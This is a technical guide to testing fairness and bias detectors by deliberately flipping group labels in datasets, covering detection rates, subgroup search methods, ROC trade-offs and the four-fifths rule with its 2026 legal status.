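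However, biased synthetic data didn't always produce an equally biased classifier. In another experiment, the researchers replaced 60% of the example records from Adult with biased ones, trained a random forest on the generated data, and tested it on real people. With Granite-8B generating the data, the gap in positive outcomes grew from 0.17 to 0.59 in the synthetic data and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the classifier's predictions. With Qwen-70B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.36 in the data but only from 0.09 to 0.11 in the predictions, so a detector that examined the classifier trained on Qwen's data would have had little new bias to find.

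Flipped labels in a prompt may also compete with what the model has already learned. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, swapped the labels on every example given to small open models, so that positive film reviews appeared as negative and vice versa. With eight examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters followed the swapped labels on about 52% of new reviews, so its answers were close to random rather than reversed.

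Larger models that reason before answering may be more susceptible to biased examples. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked GPT-5.2 and four other models which of two groups of people to save. Some prompts included three examples that favoured one group even though it had fewer people. Turning on reasoning more than tripled the effect of these examples. Other attempts to influence the models, such as citing a survey, often backfired. Across all kinds of influence, 18% of the significant effects went against the intended direction. Biased examples were among the least likely to backfire, but a tester should still check which group the injected bias harmed.

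### Checking that the bias reached the model

Before scoring a detector that examines predictions, the tester should measure the model's actual unfairness against clean labels:

1. **Train two models** with the same settings, one on the clean labels and one on the corrupted labels. If real developers would choose the cut-off using corrupted labels, do the same for the corrupted model.
2. **Test both on the same people** with clean labels. Record the approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate for each group, because a gap alone would miss a collapse like the one in COMPAS.
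3. **Repeat with different random seeds and data splits.** In Ceccon and colleagues' German credit data, the gap before any flips averaged 0.07 but had a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs, so a single run says very little.

If the detector raises no alarm, the comparison between the two models shows how to interpret that:

| Effect of the corrupted labels | Meaning of no alarm |
|---|---|
| B does worse and A doesn't | The detector missed unfairness in the model |
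| Both groups do equally worse | There is no new gap to detect, but the model is less accurate |
| Neither group is affected | The detector is right about the model |

This doesn't excuse a detector that examines labels, because the flipped labels are in the data whether or not a model learns from them.

For detectors that examine predictions, it makes more sense to report detection rates by the size of the model's gap than by the flip rate. At f = 0.2, the gap in true positive rates grew by 13 points in Adult and didn't change in Folktables. A detector that raised an alarm for Adult and not for Folktables would have been right in both cases, but a tester who counted by flip rate would give it a detection rate of 50%.

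## How sensitive have detectors proved to be?

Detectors have reliably found strong bias even when it affected only a few hundred people, but they have often missed weak bias in small groups. It's hard to be more exact because many published tests altered predictions or decisions instead of labels, and several didn't measure how often the detector raised an alarm.

### Running the trials

Sensitivity to flipped labels is a curve, because a detector that misses a flip rate of 0.1 may always catch 0.4. To draw the curve, the tester repeats the whole test many times at each flip rate:

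```
for each flip rate f in 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4:
    alarms = 0
    repeat T times:
        draw a new sample from the fair baseline
        flip each of group B's positive labels with probability f
        if the detector examines predictions:
            split the sample into training and test data
            train a new model and predict for the test data
        run the detector
        if it raises an alarm:
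            alarms = alarms + 1
            record which group it named as harmed
    detection rate at f = alarms / T
plot the detection rate against f
```

The value at f = 0 is the false alarm rate. At higher flip rates, the tester should separately report any alarms that identify group A as harmed, since those would mislead an auditor about which group was harmed.

The number of trials, T, determines how precise the curve is. If the measured detection rate is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about ±30 percentage points with 10 trials, ±10 with 100 and ±1 with 10,000. When comparing several detectors, it helps to run them all on the same samples so that none looks better because of luckier draws. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this with 100 samples of 1,000 simulated people, divided into 26 groups. It measures power as the share of truly unfair groups that a detector flags.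 With only about 38 people per group, one procedure flagged 47% of the unfair groups in one configuration.

### Why each trial needs a new sample

If every trial flips a different random set of labels in the same dataset, the results leave out chance variation in who is in the dataset, which a real auditor can't avoid.

Suppose the invented lender has 100 borrowers in each group, half of all borrowers repay, and the detector applies the four-fifths rule to the labels. The table compares reflipping the labels in a single dataset, in which exactly 50 people in each group repaid, with drawing new borrowers each time.

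| Flip rate | One dataset, reflipped | New samples, 100 per group | New samples, 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 21% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Reflipping the same dataset hides false alarms completely, because with no flips every trial uses identical data and gives the same answer. Reflipping also makes the detector look more sensitive at a flip rate of 0.3 than it would be in practice.

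A less typical dataset can be much more misleading. Suppose 55 people in group A repaid and 45 in group B. Even if the lender is fair, B will trail by ten or more in about 9% of samples this size. The disparate impact ratio is 0.82, so the detector doesn't flag the dataset, and it seems to be a reasonable baseline. But flipping two of B's labels pushes the ratio below 0.8. Reflipping this dataset at f = 0.1 would give a detection rate of 95%, whereas the average over new samples is 21%.

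A simulator can easily generate new samples. With real records, a tester can draw random subsets from a much larger dataset, or reassign people to groups at random in each trial. Drawing with replacement from a small dataset also works, but the tester should separate the training and test records first. Otherwise, copies of the same person's record can end up in both, and a model that memorised the person's label would seem to predict it.

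Larger samples make the four-fifths detector more consistent, but it still won't reliably find flip rates below 0.2. Statistical tests, by contrast, can detect smaller gaps as the sample grows. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing models that predict medical risks, includes 10,000 simulation runs with a true gap of five percentage points in true positive rates. The simulations set this gap directly instead of flipping labels. With 500 people per group, the test detected the gap 9% of the time, barely above the 5% expected with no gap. The detection rate was 26% with 2,000 per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000.

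These numbers are large partly because only people with positive labels count towards a true positive rate. None of the 78 patient groups in the tool's benchmark had 8,000 people. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. An audit of those groups would usually miss a five-point gap.

### Searching for harmed subgroups

Searching for an unknown subgroup is harder than comparing two known groups, because a search through enough subgroups will always find some that, by chance, look badly treated. *FairTest* therefore splits the data in two. It uses the first half to build a decision tree that divides people by attributes such as place or race, choosing the splits that give the strongest link between the protected attribute and the outcome. It then tests the resulting subgroups on the second half.

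The developers planted income disparities in ten subgroups of simulated users by altering an algorithm's decisions (0 or 1), without using labels. When they set the strength of the disparity, Δ, to 10%, 60% of high earners in an affected subgroup, such as white users in California, received a 1, compared with 40% of low earners.

In results averaged over ten trials per setting, the tool reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred users. In larger subgroups, it found disparities with Δ as low as 2.5%, which is a gap of 2Δ, or five percentage points, between high and low earners. Flipping 5% of the low earners' 1s to 0s and 5% of the high earners' 0s to 1s would produce the same gap.

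The tool often missed weak disparities in small subgroups, as expected from sampling error. In a subgroup of 300 people, half of them high earners, the gap between the two halves has a standard error of 5.8 points. A five-point gap is hard to distinguish from noise, but a 20-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. With 10,000 people, the standard error is one point, and a five-point gap is easy to detect.

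*FairTest* made no false discoveries in any setting. That's impressive, but each setting had only ten trials, and a detector that makes no mistakes in ten trials could still have a true error rate as high as 26%. The baseline was also very favourable. The original decisions were random, so no legitimate difference between rich and poor users could cause a false discovery.

The search method called *bias scan* looks for subgroups whose outcomes don't match a model's predictions. It comes from Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*. Write y for a person's outcome (1 or 0) and r for the model's predicted chance of a 1. For a subgroup S, the score is

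score(S) = the maximum over q of [log(q) × sum of y − sum of log(1 − r + qr)]

where both sums run over the people in S. The factor q represents how far the subgroup's true odds are from the predicted odds, so q = 1 means that the predictions are right. The scan looks for the subgroup with the highest score, then compares that score with the highest ones from simulated data in which the predictions are correct. Zhang and Neill's data had four features with six values each, which allows almost 16 million subgroups. The scan avoids checking them all by improving the choice of values for one feature at a time.

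To test the scan, Zhang and Neill created a mismatch of 1.5 in log-odds between predictions and simulated outcomes for 100 people. This is a strong bias, since a shift of that size against someone would reduce a 50% chance to 18%, equivalent to a flip rate of 64%. They compared the scan with lasso, a regression method that keeps only the strongest patterns, and set both to a 5% false alarm rate on data with no injected bias.

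When the bias was spread over several related combinations of features, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and lasso about 25%. The scan also identified the affected people more accurately. In one of these settings, it found 75% of them on average, and 80% of the people it flagged were affected, compared with 35% and 45% for lasso. But lasso had the higher detection rate when all 100 affected people shared a single combination of two or three features. This makes sense because lasso considers each combination separately, whereas the scan can pool weak evidence from several.

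The concentrated and dispersed settings are harder to compare because their datasets differ in size. Zhang and Neill kept people evenly distributed over the combinations of features, so they had to vary the total. If a biased group of 100 people fills one of the 36 combinations of two features, the dataset must have about 3,600 people. If the group fills four combinations, the dataset has only about 900, and the biased share rises from 3% to 11%. Comparisons between the two methods within a setting don't have this problem.

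More recently, Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapted a method that psychologists use to check whether test questions are unfair to some groups. Older search tools often have to divide a feature such as age into bands, and a bad choice of bands can hide a harmed group. FairTree instead sorts people by age and keeps a running total of the model's errors:

W = (sum of the errors so far − number of people so far × average error) / (σ√n)

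Here an error is the prediction minus the label, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and n is the number of people. If the errors don't depend on age, W fluctuates around zero. The detector raises an alarm if W ever exceeds 1.358 in absolute value, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people are over 40, half of all labels are positive, and a tester flips 20% of the positive labels of those over 40. If the model ignores the flips, its average error becomes 0.1 higher for the older half. With σ at about 0.5, this drift alone raises W to 1.58 at age 40, which is enough for an alarm. With 500 people, the drift raises W to only 1.12, so an alarm would occur only if random variation raised W further.

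In simulations, Debelak found that this version had a satisfactory false alarm rate and detected more than a version based on shuffling.

These results may not apply to label bias that a model has already learned. Bias scan and FairTree detect disagreement between predictions and recorded outcomes. If a model has learned to reproduce group B's corrupted labels, its predictions will match the recorded outcomes, and these detectors may find nothing. *FairTest* doesn't have this weakness when it examines decisions alone, but it can then flag a legitimate difference between groups as bias.

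### Reacting to the wrong kind of difference

Ideally, a detector responds to the bias it's meant to find and to little else. Boxer and colleagues tested this with Conditional Bias Scan, a successor to bias scan that compares members of a protected group with similar people outside it. The predictions here are of people's risk of reoffending, so a higher prediction is worse for the person.

The scan has four main variants. Two compare predictions among people with the same outcome, much as equalized odds does. The other two compare outcomes among people with the same prediction. Within each pair, one variant uses the estimated risk and the other uses only whether that risk is above 50%.

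Boxer and colleagues injected bias into a random subgroup either by raising the predicted risks or by lowering the true risks and redrawing the outcomes. The second method is closer to label flipping because it changes the outcomes and leaves the predictions alone. They measured success by overlap, the number of people in both the injected and detected subgroups divided by the number in either. If the tester biased 200 people and the scan picked out 250, of whom 150 were among the biased, the overlap is 150/300, or 0.5.

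The average overlap measures how well the scan locates bias, so an overlap of 0.5 doesn't mean a detection rate of 50%. The scan returns its most suspicious subgroup, and an auditor is alerted only if the evidence passes a separate test.

The table shows which injection each pair of variants located best and how each variant reacted to the harmless control, which shifts a subgroup's true and predicted risks together.

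| What the variant compares | Located best | Reaction to a harmless shift |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risks, same outcome | Altered predictions | Flagged a higher base rate |
| High-risk classifications, same outcome | Altered predictions | Flagged a higher base rate |
| Outcomes, same estimated risk | Altered outcomes | Little or none |
| Outcomes, same classification | Altered outcomes | Flagged a much lower base rate |

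Each pair did best when the injection altered the quantity that pair examines. A tester who picks an injection to match the detector's definition of bias therefore tends to get a flattering result. All four variants located the injected bias better than two earlier tools, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, though Boxer and colleagues had to modify both tools for the comparison. The earlier tools did much better when the bias affected the entire protected group.

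Combining the two kinds of change shows how easily a tester could give a detector undeserved credit. With injected bias of the same strength, the same-outcome variants located the subgroup almost perfectly when there was also a large harmless rise in the base rate, but their overlap with the subgroup was close to zero when the base rate fell by the same amount.

A bias detector can flag predictions that are accurate. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) gives an example in which everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49% chance. If a court treats anyone above 50% as high-risk, the first group's false positive rate is 100% and the second's is 0%, even though every predicted probability is exactly right.

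Menghani and colleagues' solution is to allow a difference in false positive rates in proportion to the difference in base rates:

FPR(S) − FPR(others) ≤ λ × (base rate of S − base rate of others)

This applies if S has the higher base rate. Otherwise, S's false positive rate must not be higher at all. When λ is 0, the detector ignores base rates and flags any significant gap. When λ is very large, the detector accepts the gap for almost any difference in base rates. In the example above, the false positive rates differ by 1 and the base rates by 0.02, so λ would have to be at least 50 for the detector to accept the gap.

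To test the method on biased predictions, Menghani and colleagues used people's attributes from COMPAS, simulated their outcomes, and raised the predicted risks in a random subgroup. They ran 200 trials at each setting. The detector located subtle bias better with a moderate λ than with a very low or very high one. When λ was too low, it rated groups whose base rates really differed as more biased than the subgroup with raised risks. When λ was too high, it discounted the planted bias along with the real differences. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which λ works best, but can choose one by deciding how much inequality in error rates a difference in base rates should justify.

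A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by missing one bias because it was built for another. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) examines this for language models that state how confident they are in an answer. Suppose a model is 65% confident, but is right 75% of the time for one subgroup and 55% for an equally large one. Its average accuracy is still 65%, so a test that looks only at confidence scores finds nothing, while a test that compares errors between subgroups finds the gap. If the model were instead overconfident by the same amount for both subgroups, the subgroup test would find nothing and the first test could detect the error. The paper's experiments confirm that each test misses the planted error that the other was designed to detect.

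### Three measures for a dataset

Two of the three measures that Ceccon and colleagues built are simple. They measure underrepresentation by subtracting group B's share of the dataset from group A's, and they use subgroup separability for proxies. Their measure for label bias, *separation difference*, is more complicated.

It starts with a model trained on part of the data, which gives everyone in the other part a score. Let xAUC(A, B) be the chance that a random person with a positive label in A scores higher than a random person with a negative label in B. AUC(A) is the same comparison with both people in A. Then

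separation difference = ½ [xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A)] + ½ [AUC(A) − AUC(B)]

With its terms rearranged, the measure is how well A's positives rank above the negatives of both groups, minus how well B's positives rank above those same negatives. A value above zero suggests bias against B. The measure requires no clean labels, so it is practical for an auditor.

In the invented lender's records, with a random 20% of B's "repaid" labels flipped, the response depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart:

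| | xAUC(A, B) | xAUC(B, A) | AUC(A) | AUC(B) | Separation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Flipped labels, separate rules | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Flipped labels, blended rule | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0 |

These figures use the earlier mix of strong, borderline and weak applicants, and count ties as half. With separate rules, the model gives B's members lower scores, so B's positives fall in the ranking. With a blended rule, the flipped labels only add some high-scoring people to B's negatives. This makes the ranking worse for both groups' positives by the same amount, so the two halves of the formula cancel. A reading of zero could therefore mean that the labels are unbiased or that the model can't distinguish the groups.

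Ceccon and colleagues tested the three measures by injecting each bias at several strengths. They removed up to 95% of group B, flipped up to 95% of its positive labels, or added a feature whose correlation with group ranged from 0 to 1. They stopped at 95% because some of the measures can't be computed if everything is removed or flipped. In nearly all the datasets, each measure changed strongly as the bias it was meant to detect increased, and stayed fairly level as the other two increased.

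Half of those level results were inevitable. The number of people in each group doesn't depend on labels or other features, so flipping labels or adding a proxy can't change it. Separability doesn't depend on labels either. The more informative results are that separation difference stayed fairly level when the researchers removed people or added proxies, and that separability stayed fairly level when they removed people. Even then, severe underrepresentation made both measures vary widely between runs. That isn't surprising, since removing 95% of the young applicants in the German credit data, for instance, would leave about ten people to divide between training and testing.

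The exception was COMPAS, where separation difference barely increased with the flip rate. The blended rule may partly explain this, because race is fairly hard to predict from the other features in COMPAS. But it can't fully explain it, because race is just as hard to predict in Folktables, where the measure responded clearly.

Injecting one bias at a time also misses the interaction between label bias and proxies. The lender example suggests that a proxy might not affect separation difference when labels are clean, but could greatly increase it when they are biased. If so, two datasets with the same flip rate could have very different readings. A better test would vary flip rate and proxy strength together. It would also need an alarm threshold to turn the readings into a detection rate.

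### Finding the individual flipped labels

Some methods are designed to identify the people whose labels are wrong. This is more useful than detecting bias only at the group level if somebody can review the cases. When researchers flip the labels themselves, they can check every person the method identifies.

*FAIRLABEL*, the 2023 method from Sengamedu and Pham, is mainly a remedy, but its first stage is a detector:

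1. Train a classifier on group A only.
2. Use it to predict labels for group B.
3. Flag everyone in B who has a negative label but a positive prediction.

Training on A alone keeps B's corrupted labels from influencing the classifier. The baseline method trains on everyone, then flags people the same way. To compare the two, Sengamedu and Pham generated three kinds of synthetic dataset with 100,000 people each and flipped labels at a rate of 0.2.

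The *correct flip rate*, the share of injected flips that the method found, was 86.7% for FAIRLABEL and 71.9% for the baseline. The *missed flip rate* was 20.0% for FAIRLABEL and 11.5% for the baseline. Despite its name, this second rate seems to be the share of correct negative labels that the method wrongly changed. If it were the share of injected flips that the method missed, FAIRLABEL's two rates would add up to 100%, not 106.7%. Sengamedu and Pham also note that FAIRLABEL incorrectly changes labels more often than the baseline does, which is consistent with this interpretation.

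On that reading, FAIRLABEL flags many labels by mistake. Suppose group B has 1,000 people, 500 of whom deserve positive labels, and the tester flips 100 of those labels to negative.

| | Flipped labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of flagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRLABEL | 87 of 100 | 100 of 500 | 46% |
| Baseline | 72 of 100 | 57 of 500 | 56% |

FAIRLABEL finds more of the flips, but over half of the people it flags had the right label. Its flags would be even less accurate at lower flip rates, because there would be fewer flips to find among the same number of correct labels.

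The method also assumes that the rule for group A is right for group B. That was true by design in at least one synthetic dataset, where group membership was random and did not affect the true labels. If a feature such as a short credit history predicted default differently in each group, the classifier could flag people in B who really did default.

The more recent method of Jørgensen and colleagues scores each training example by its influence on the model's mistakes. They calculate the influence on a single test example as

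influence = −(gradient of the test loss) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the training loss)

The loss measures how wrong the model is about an example, and its gradient describes how the loss would change with small adjustments to the model. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes, and is so large for a neural network that the researchers had to approximate it. A positive score means giving the training example more weight would make the model's mistake worse, so a label that often has a high score is suspicious.

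The handwritten digits gave much cleaner results than FAIRLABEL's synthetic data. The detector flagged almost 90% of the flipped digit labels (about 1,070) and 0.4% of the others (about 40), so about 96% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. On the chest X-rays, flipped labels also tended to have higher scores than the others.

The comparison isn't like for like, though. Distinguishing fours from nines is easy for a neural network, so a wrong label stands out. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped only the training labels, so they could identify the model's mistakes using correct test labels, which an auditor may not have. They could also see which threshold separated the flipped labels from the others, whereas an auditor would have to choose one without knowing which labels were wrong.

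Neither method on its own shows that errors are more common in one group. Even with no flips, FAIRLABEL would probably flag about 20% of B's negative labels. In the example above, it flags 187 of B's 600 negative labels, or 31%. To detect label bias with this list, a tester would need to know how many labels the method flags in fair data, and report bias only when the number is clearly higher.

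## How does the alarm threshold trade false alarms against missed bias?

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it catch more bias but also raise more false alarms. With large groups, there's usually a threshold that keeps both false alarms and missed bias rare, but with small groups there often isn't, and the tester can only choose which error to have more of. For a detector that compares the labels of two groups, the tester can use a little algebra to calculate both error rates at a given threshold before running any trials.

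### Deriving the two error rates

One possible detector computes the statistical parity difference on the labels and raises an alarm when its absolute value exceeds a threshold, t. Each group has n people and, in the fair baseline, a base rate of p.

Even in fair data the observed difference is rarely zero, because each group is only a sample. The variance of one group's observed rate is p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent groups add up, so the standard error of the difference is

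SE₀ = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Unless n is small, the difference roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

false alarm rate = 2Φ(−t/SE₀)

The 2 is there because chance can put either group behind.

Flipping a share f of B's positive labels moves the centre of the curve to −fp, as derived earlier. It also changes B's base rate to p′ = p(1 − f), and so changes the standard error slightly:

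SE₁ = √([p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)]/n)

detection rate = Φ((fp − t)/SE₁) + Φ(−(fp + t)/SE₁)

The first term covers alarms that correctly name B as the harmed group. The second covers alarms that name A, and is usually tiny.

Suppose that p = 0.4 and f = 0.15, so the flips lower B's rate by six percentage points, from 40% to 34%.

| People per group | Threshold t | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
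| 200 | 0.05 | 31% | 59% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | almost 0% | 3% |

A threshold of 0.05 works fairly well with 1,000 people per group. With only 200 per group, the detector wrongly flags nearly a third of fair datasets at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.10 fixes that, but the detector then misses four in five biased datasets.

More data doesn't help a detector whose threshold is above the gap it's supposed to find. At t = 0.10, the detection rate is lower with more people. The injected gap is only 0.06, so the detector raises an alarm only when chance adds another 0.04, which happens less often in a large sample.

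### The ROC curve

Two thresholds give two points on a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. The curve starts with both rates at 0%, when the threshold is too high for any alarm, and ends with both at 100%, when the detector always raises one. A detector that raised alarms at random would follow the straight line between those endpoints.

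The table follows the curve for the same injection (p = 0.4, f = 0.15).

| False alarm rate | t, 200 per group | Detection rate | t, 1,000 per group | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.126 | 8% | 0.056 | 57% |
| 5% | 0.096 | 23% | 0.043 | 79% |
| 10% | 0.081 | 34% | 0.036 | 87% |
| 20% | 0.063 | 48% | 0.028 | 93% |
| 50% | 0.033 | 74% | 0.015 | 98% |

With 10,000 people per group, the detection rate is above 99% in every row. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. To get a better curve, the tester needs more people, a stronger injection or a better detector. A published curve therefore means little without the flip rate, base rate and group sizes.

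If the user already knows which group might be harmed, the detector can ignore gaps in the other direction. At a 5% false alarm rate, this raises the detection rate from 23% to 33% with 200 people per group, and from 79% to 87% with 1,000. But a tester who knows that B is the harmed group only because they flipped B's labels shouldn't restrict the detector this way.

People often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it. For the one-directional detector, this is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted dataset shows a larger gap against B than a randomly chosen clean one. It's about 0.81 with 200 people per group and 0.97 with 1,000. The area describes all thresholds together, so it can be high even when a particular threshold performs badly. With 1,000 people per group and t = 0.10, the detector would still miss 97% of the biased datasets.

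### The smallest flip rate a detector can find

A tester can also fix the two error rates and find how strong the bias must be for the detector to meet them. A common choice is a 5% false alarm rate and a detection rate (power) of 80%.

For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold must be 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the average gap after flipping must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Ignoring the small difference between SE₀ and SE₁, this gives

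fp = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

and dividing by p gives the smallest detectable flip rate:

f = 2.80 × √(2(1 − p)/(pn))

| Base rate | 200 per group | 1,000 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

(The formula slightly overstates the largest flip rates, because B's labels vary less once few of them are positive.)

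Halving the detectable flip rate takes four times as many people. Detection is much harder when positive labels are rare, because flipping a given share of them creates a smaller gap. With 200 people per group and a base rate of 10%, flipping three quarters of B's positive labels could still have a fair chance of going undetected.

Extra data on group A helps only a little when group B is small. With unequal groups, 2/n becomes 1/n(A) + 1/n(B), which depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If B has 200 people and A has 10,000, the detectable flip rate at a base rate of 40% is still about a quarter.

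These figures also help in planning a validation study. If a tester injects bias at f = 0.1 into a dataset with 200 people per group and the detector finds nothing, the tester has learned very little about the detector.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. An advisory committee had suggested a simple ratio partly because it feared that a statistical test would be too hard for many of the people enforcing the rules.

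A detector that checks only whether the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 omits the qualifications in the four-fifths rule, as published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps can still count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", while larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers and aren't statistically significant. If there are too few people for a reliable answer, the agencies may look at a longer period or at similar uses of the procedure elsewhere. An employer can also justify a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job.

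To derive the bare rule's error rates, rewrite "B's rate is less than 0.8 times A's" as "B's rate minus 0.8 times A's rate is negative". After flipping, this quantity has

mean = (0.2 − f)p

variance = [p′(1 − p′) + 0.64p(1 − p)]/n

The share of the bell curve below zero is the chance of an alarm that names B. For a base rate of 40%:

| Flip rate | 200 per group | 1,000 per group | 10,000 per group |
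|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 32% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 85% | 100% |

Flipping 20% of B's positive labels puts the true ratio at exactly 0.8, so the observed ratio is about equally likely to fall above or below 0.8, however many people are in the data. Below that flip rate, more data makes detection less likely. This is a defect if the user thinks that passing the rule means the labels are unbiased. But if 0.8 is a deliberate judgement about how much disparity to tolerate, the rule should not flag a flip rate of 0.15, and a tester who counts that as a miss disagrees with the judgement.

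The false alarm rate depends heavily on the base rate. With 200 people per group and no flips, it is just under 4% at a base rate of 40%, but 23% at a base rate of 10%. These figures count only alarms for bias against B. The guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest rate, so either of two groups can be flagged, and the chance of some alarm is twice as high, about 7% and 46% respectively.

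Comparing more groups makes false alarms more common. Suppose ten groups of 200 people all have a true rate of 40%. By chance alone, the lowest observed rate will average about 35% and the highest about 45%, a ratio of 0.76, so an alarm is the typical result even when everybody is treated equally.

### Studies of the rule in hiring

Personnel researchers soon noticed these problems. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) calculated both error rates for two and three groups and concluded that the rule would miss many cases of discrimination and would often flag fair procedures as discriminatory. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) calculated exact error rates for employers who select a fixed number of people, which is common in hiring.

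Suppose an employer picks 20 people by lottery from 100 applicants in A and 100 in B. If 11 come from A and 9 from B, the ratio is 0.82 and the employer passes. If one hire shifts from B to A, the ratio drops to 0.67 and the employer fails. This lottery will produce a ratio below 0.8 against one group or the other about 48% of the time.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, simulated employers who screened applicants in two stages. In their first study, the groups had identical score distributions, so every alarm was false. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, false alarms occurred in 10% to 35% of cases when the employers were selective. The formula above gives a similar false alarm rate of 27% for 24 minority applicants, 176 others and a single stage that accepts 30%.

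Their second study used realistic group differences in average test scores. A cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview broke the rule about 75% of the time. Those alarms reflect real gaps in selection rates, but the ratio can't show whether the cause is an unfair test or a difference in the skills the job requires.

Roth and colleagues found that also requiring statistical significance removed many of the false alarms, but this second test removes correct alarms too. With 200 people per group and a base rate of 10%, adding a 5% significance test lowers the false alarm rate against B from 23% to about 2.5%. At a flip rate of 0.3, it also lowers the detection rate from 66% to below 20%. There are too few positive labels for a detector to both avoid false alarms and catch bias reliably.

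Another proposal is to drop the ratio and use only a significance test. Cascio and Aguinis quote Shoben's 1978 argument for this, which is that the rule doesn't account for sample size or the size of the gap between selection rates. Rates of 2% and 3% fail the rule with a gap of one percentage point, while rates of 78% and 96% pass with a gap of 18 points.

In very large samples, a significance test alone can flag gaps too small to matter. With a million people per group and a base rate of 40%, it would usually detect a flip rate of 0.005, which changes B's rate by 0.2 percentage points. It seems best to require both a gap large enough to matter and enough data to distinguish it from chance, as the guidelines suggest.

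### What the rule's legal status is now

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI. (Title VII is the main federal law against employment discrimination.) The government's position has since changed. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argued that they make employers liable for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions.

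The opinion didn't repeal anything. It describes the guidelines as "still in effect today", and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that it lacks the force of law. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

But agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The rescission wouldn't change how other agencies apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White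 House for review. The same month, Law360's *Employment Authority* covered a disparate-impact case headed to the Supreme Court that could also affect employment law.

The legal dispute is about whether unequal outcomes should create liability, not about sampling error, so its result won't make 0.8 a better or worse threshold for a detector. But the dispute does weaken the argument that 0.8 is a safe default because the law uses it.

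### How often is an alarm right?

A false alarm rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are right. That share also depends on *prevalence*, the proportion of datasets that really are biased. Writing π for prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 datasets, of which 100 have a flip rate of 0.15 and 900 are fair. The base rate is 40%, as before.

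| People per group, threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share biased when there's no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, t = 0.05 | 68 | 20 | 77% | 4% |
| 200, t = 0.05 | 59 | 277 | 18% | 6% |
| 200, t = 0.10 | 20 | 37 | 35% | 8% |

In the second row, more than four alarms in five are false, even though the detection rate is 59%. A dataset that raises no alarm still has a 6% chance of being biased, which is only slightly lower than the 10% chance before the auditor ran the detector.

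Validation studies can hide this problem by using equal numbers of clean and corrupted datasets. With 200 people per group and t = 0.05, such a study would find that 66% of alarms were right. That figure holds for the study but is far too high for an auditor who works where bias is less common. With the same group size and threshold, the prevalence of label bias would have to be about 34% for an alarm to be as likely right as wrong. Nobody knows the real prevalence, so a tester should report D and F and let users try several values.

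### When one error costs more than the other

The usual 5% false alarm rate is a convention, and it may be a poor choice if the two errors have very different consequences. If a missed bias costs M and a false alarm costs C, the expected cost per dataset is

π(1 − D)M + (1 − π)FC

If the detector misses bias, a lender might wrongly refuse people loans for years. A false alarm might take up a few days of an analyst's time, or do much more harm if the lender "corrects" labels that were already fair.

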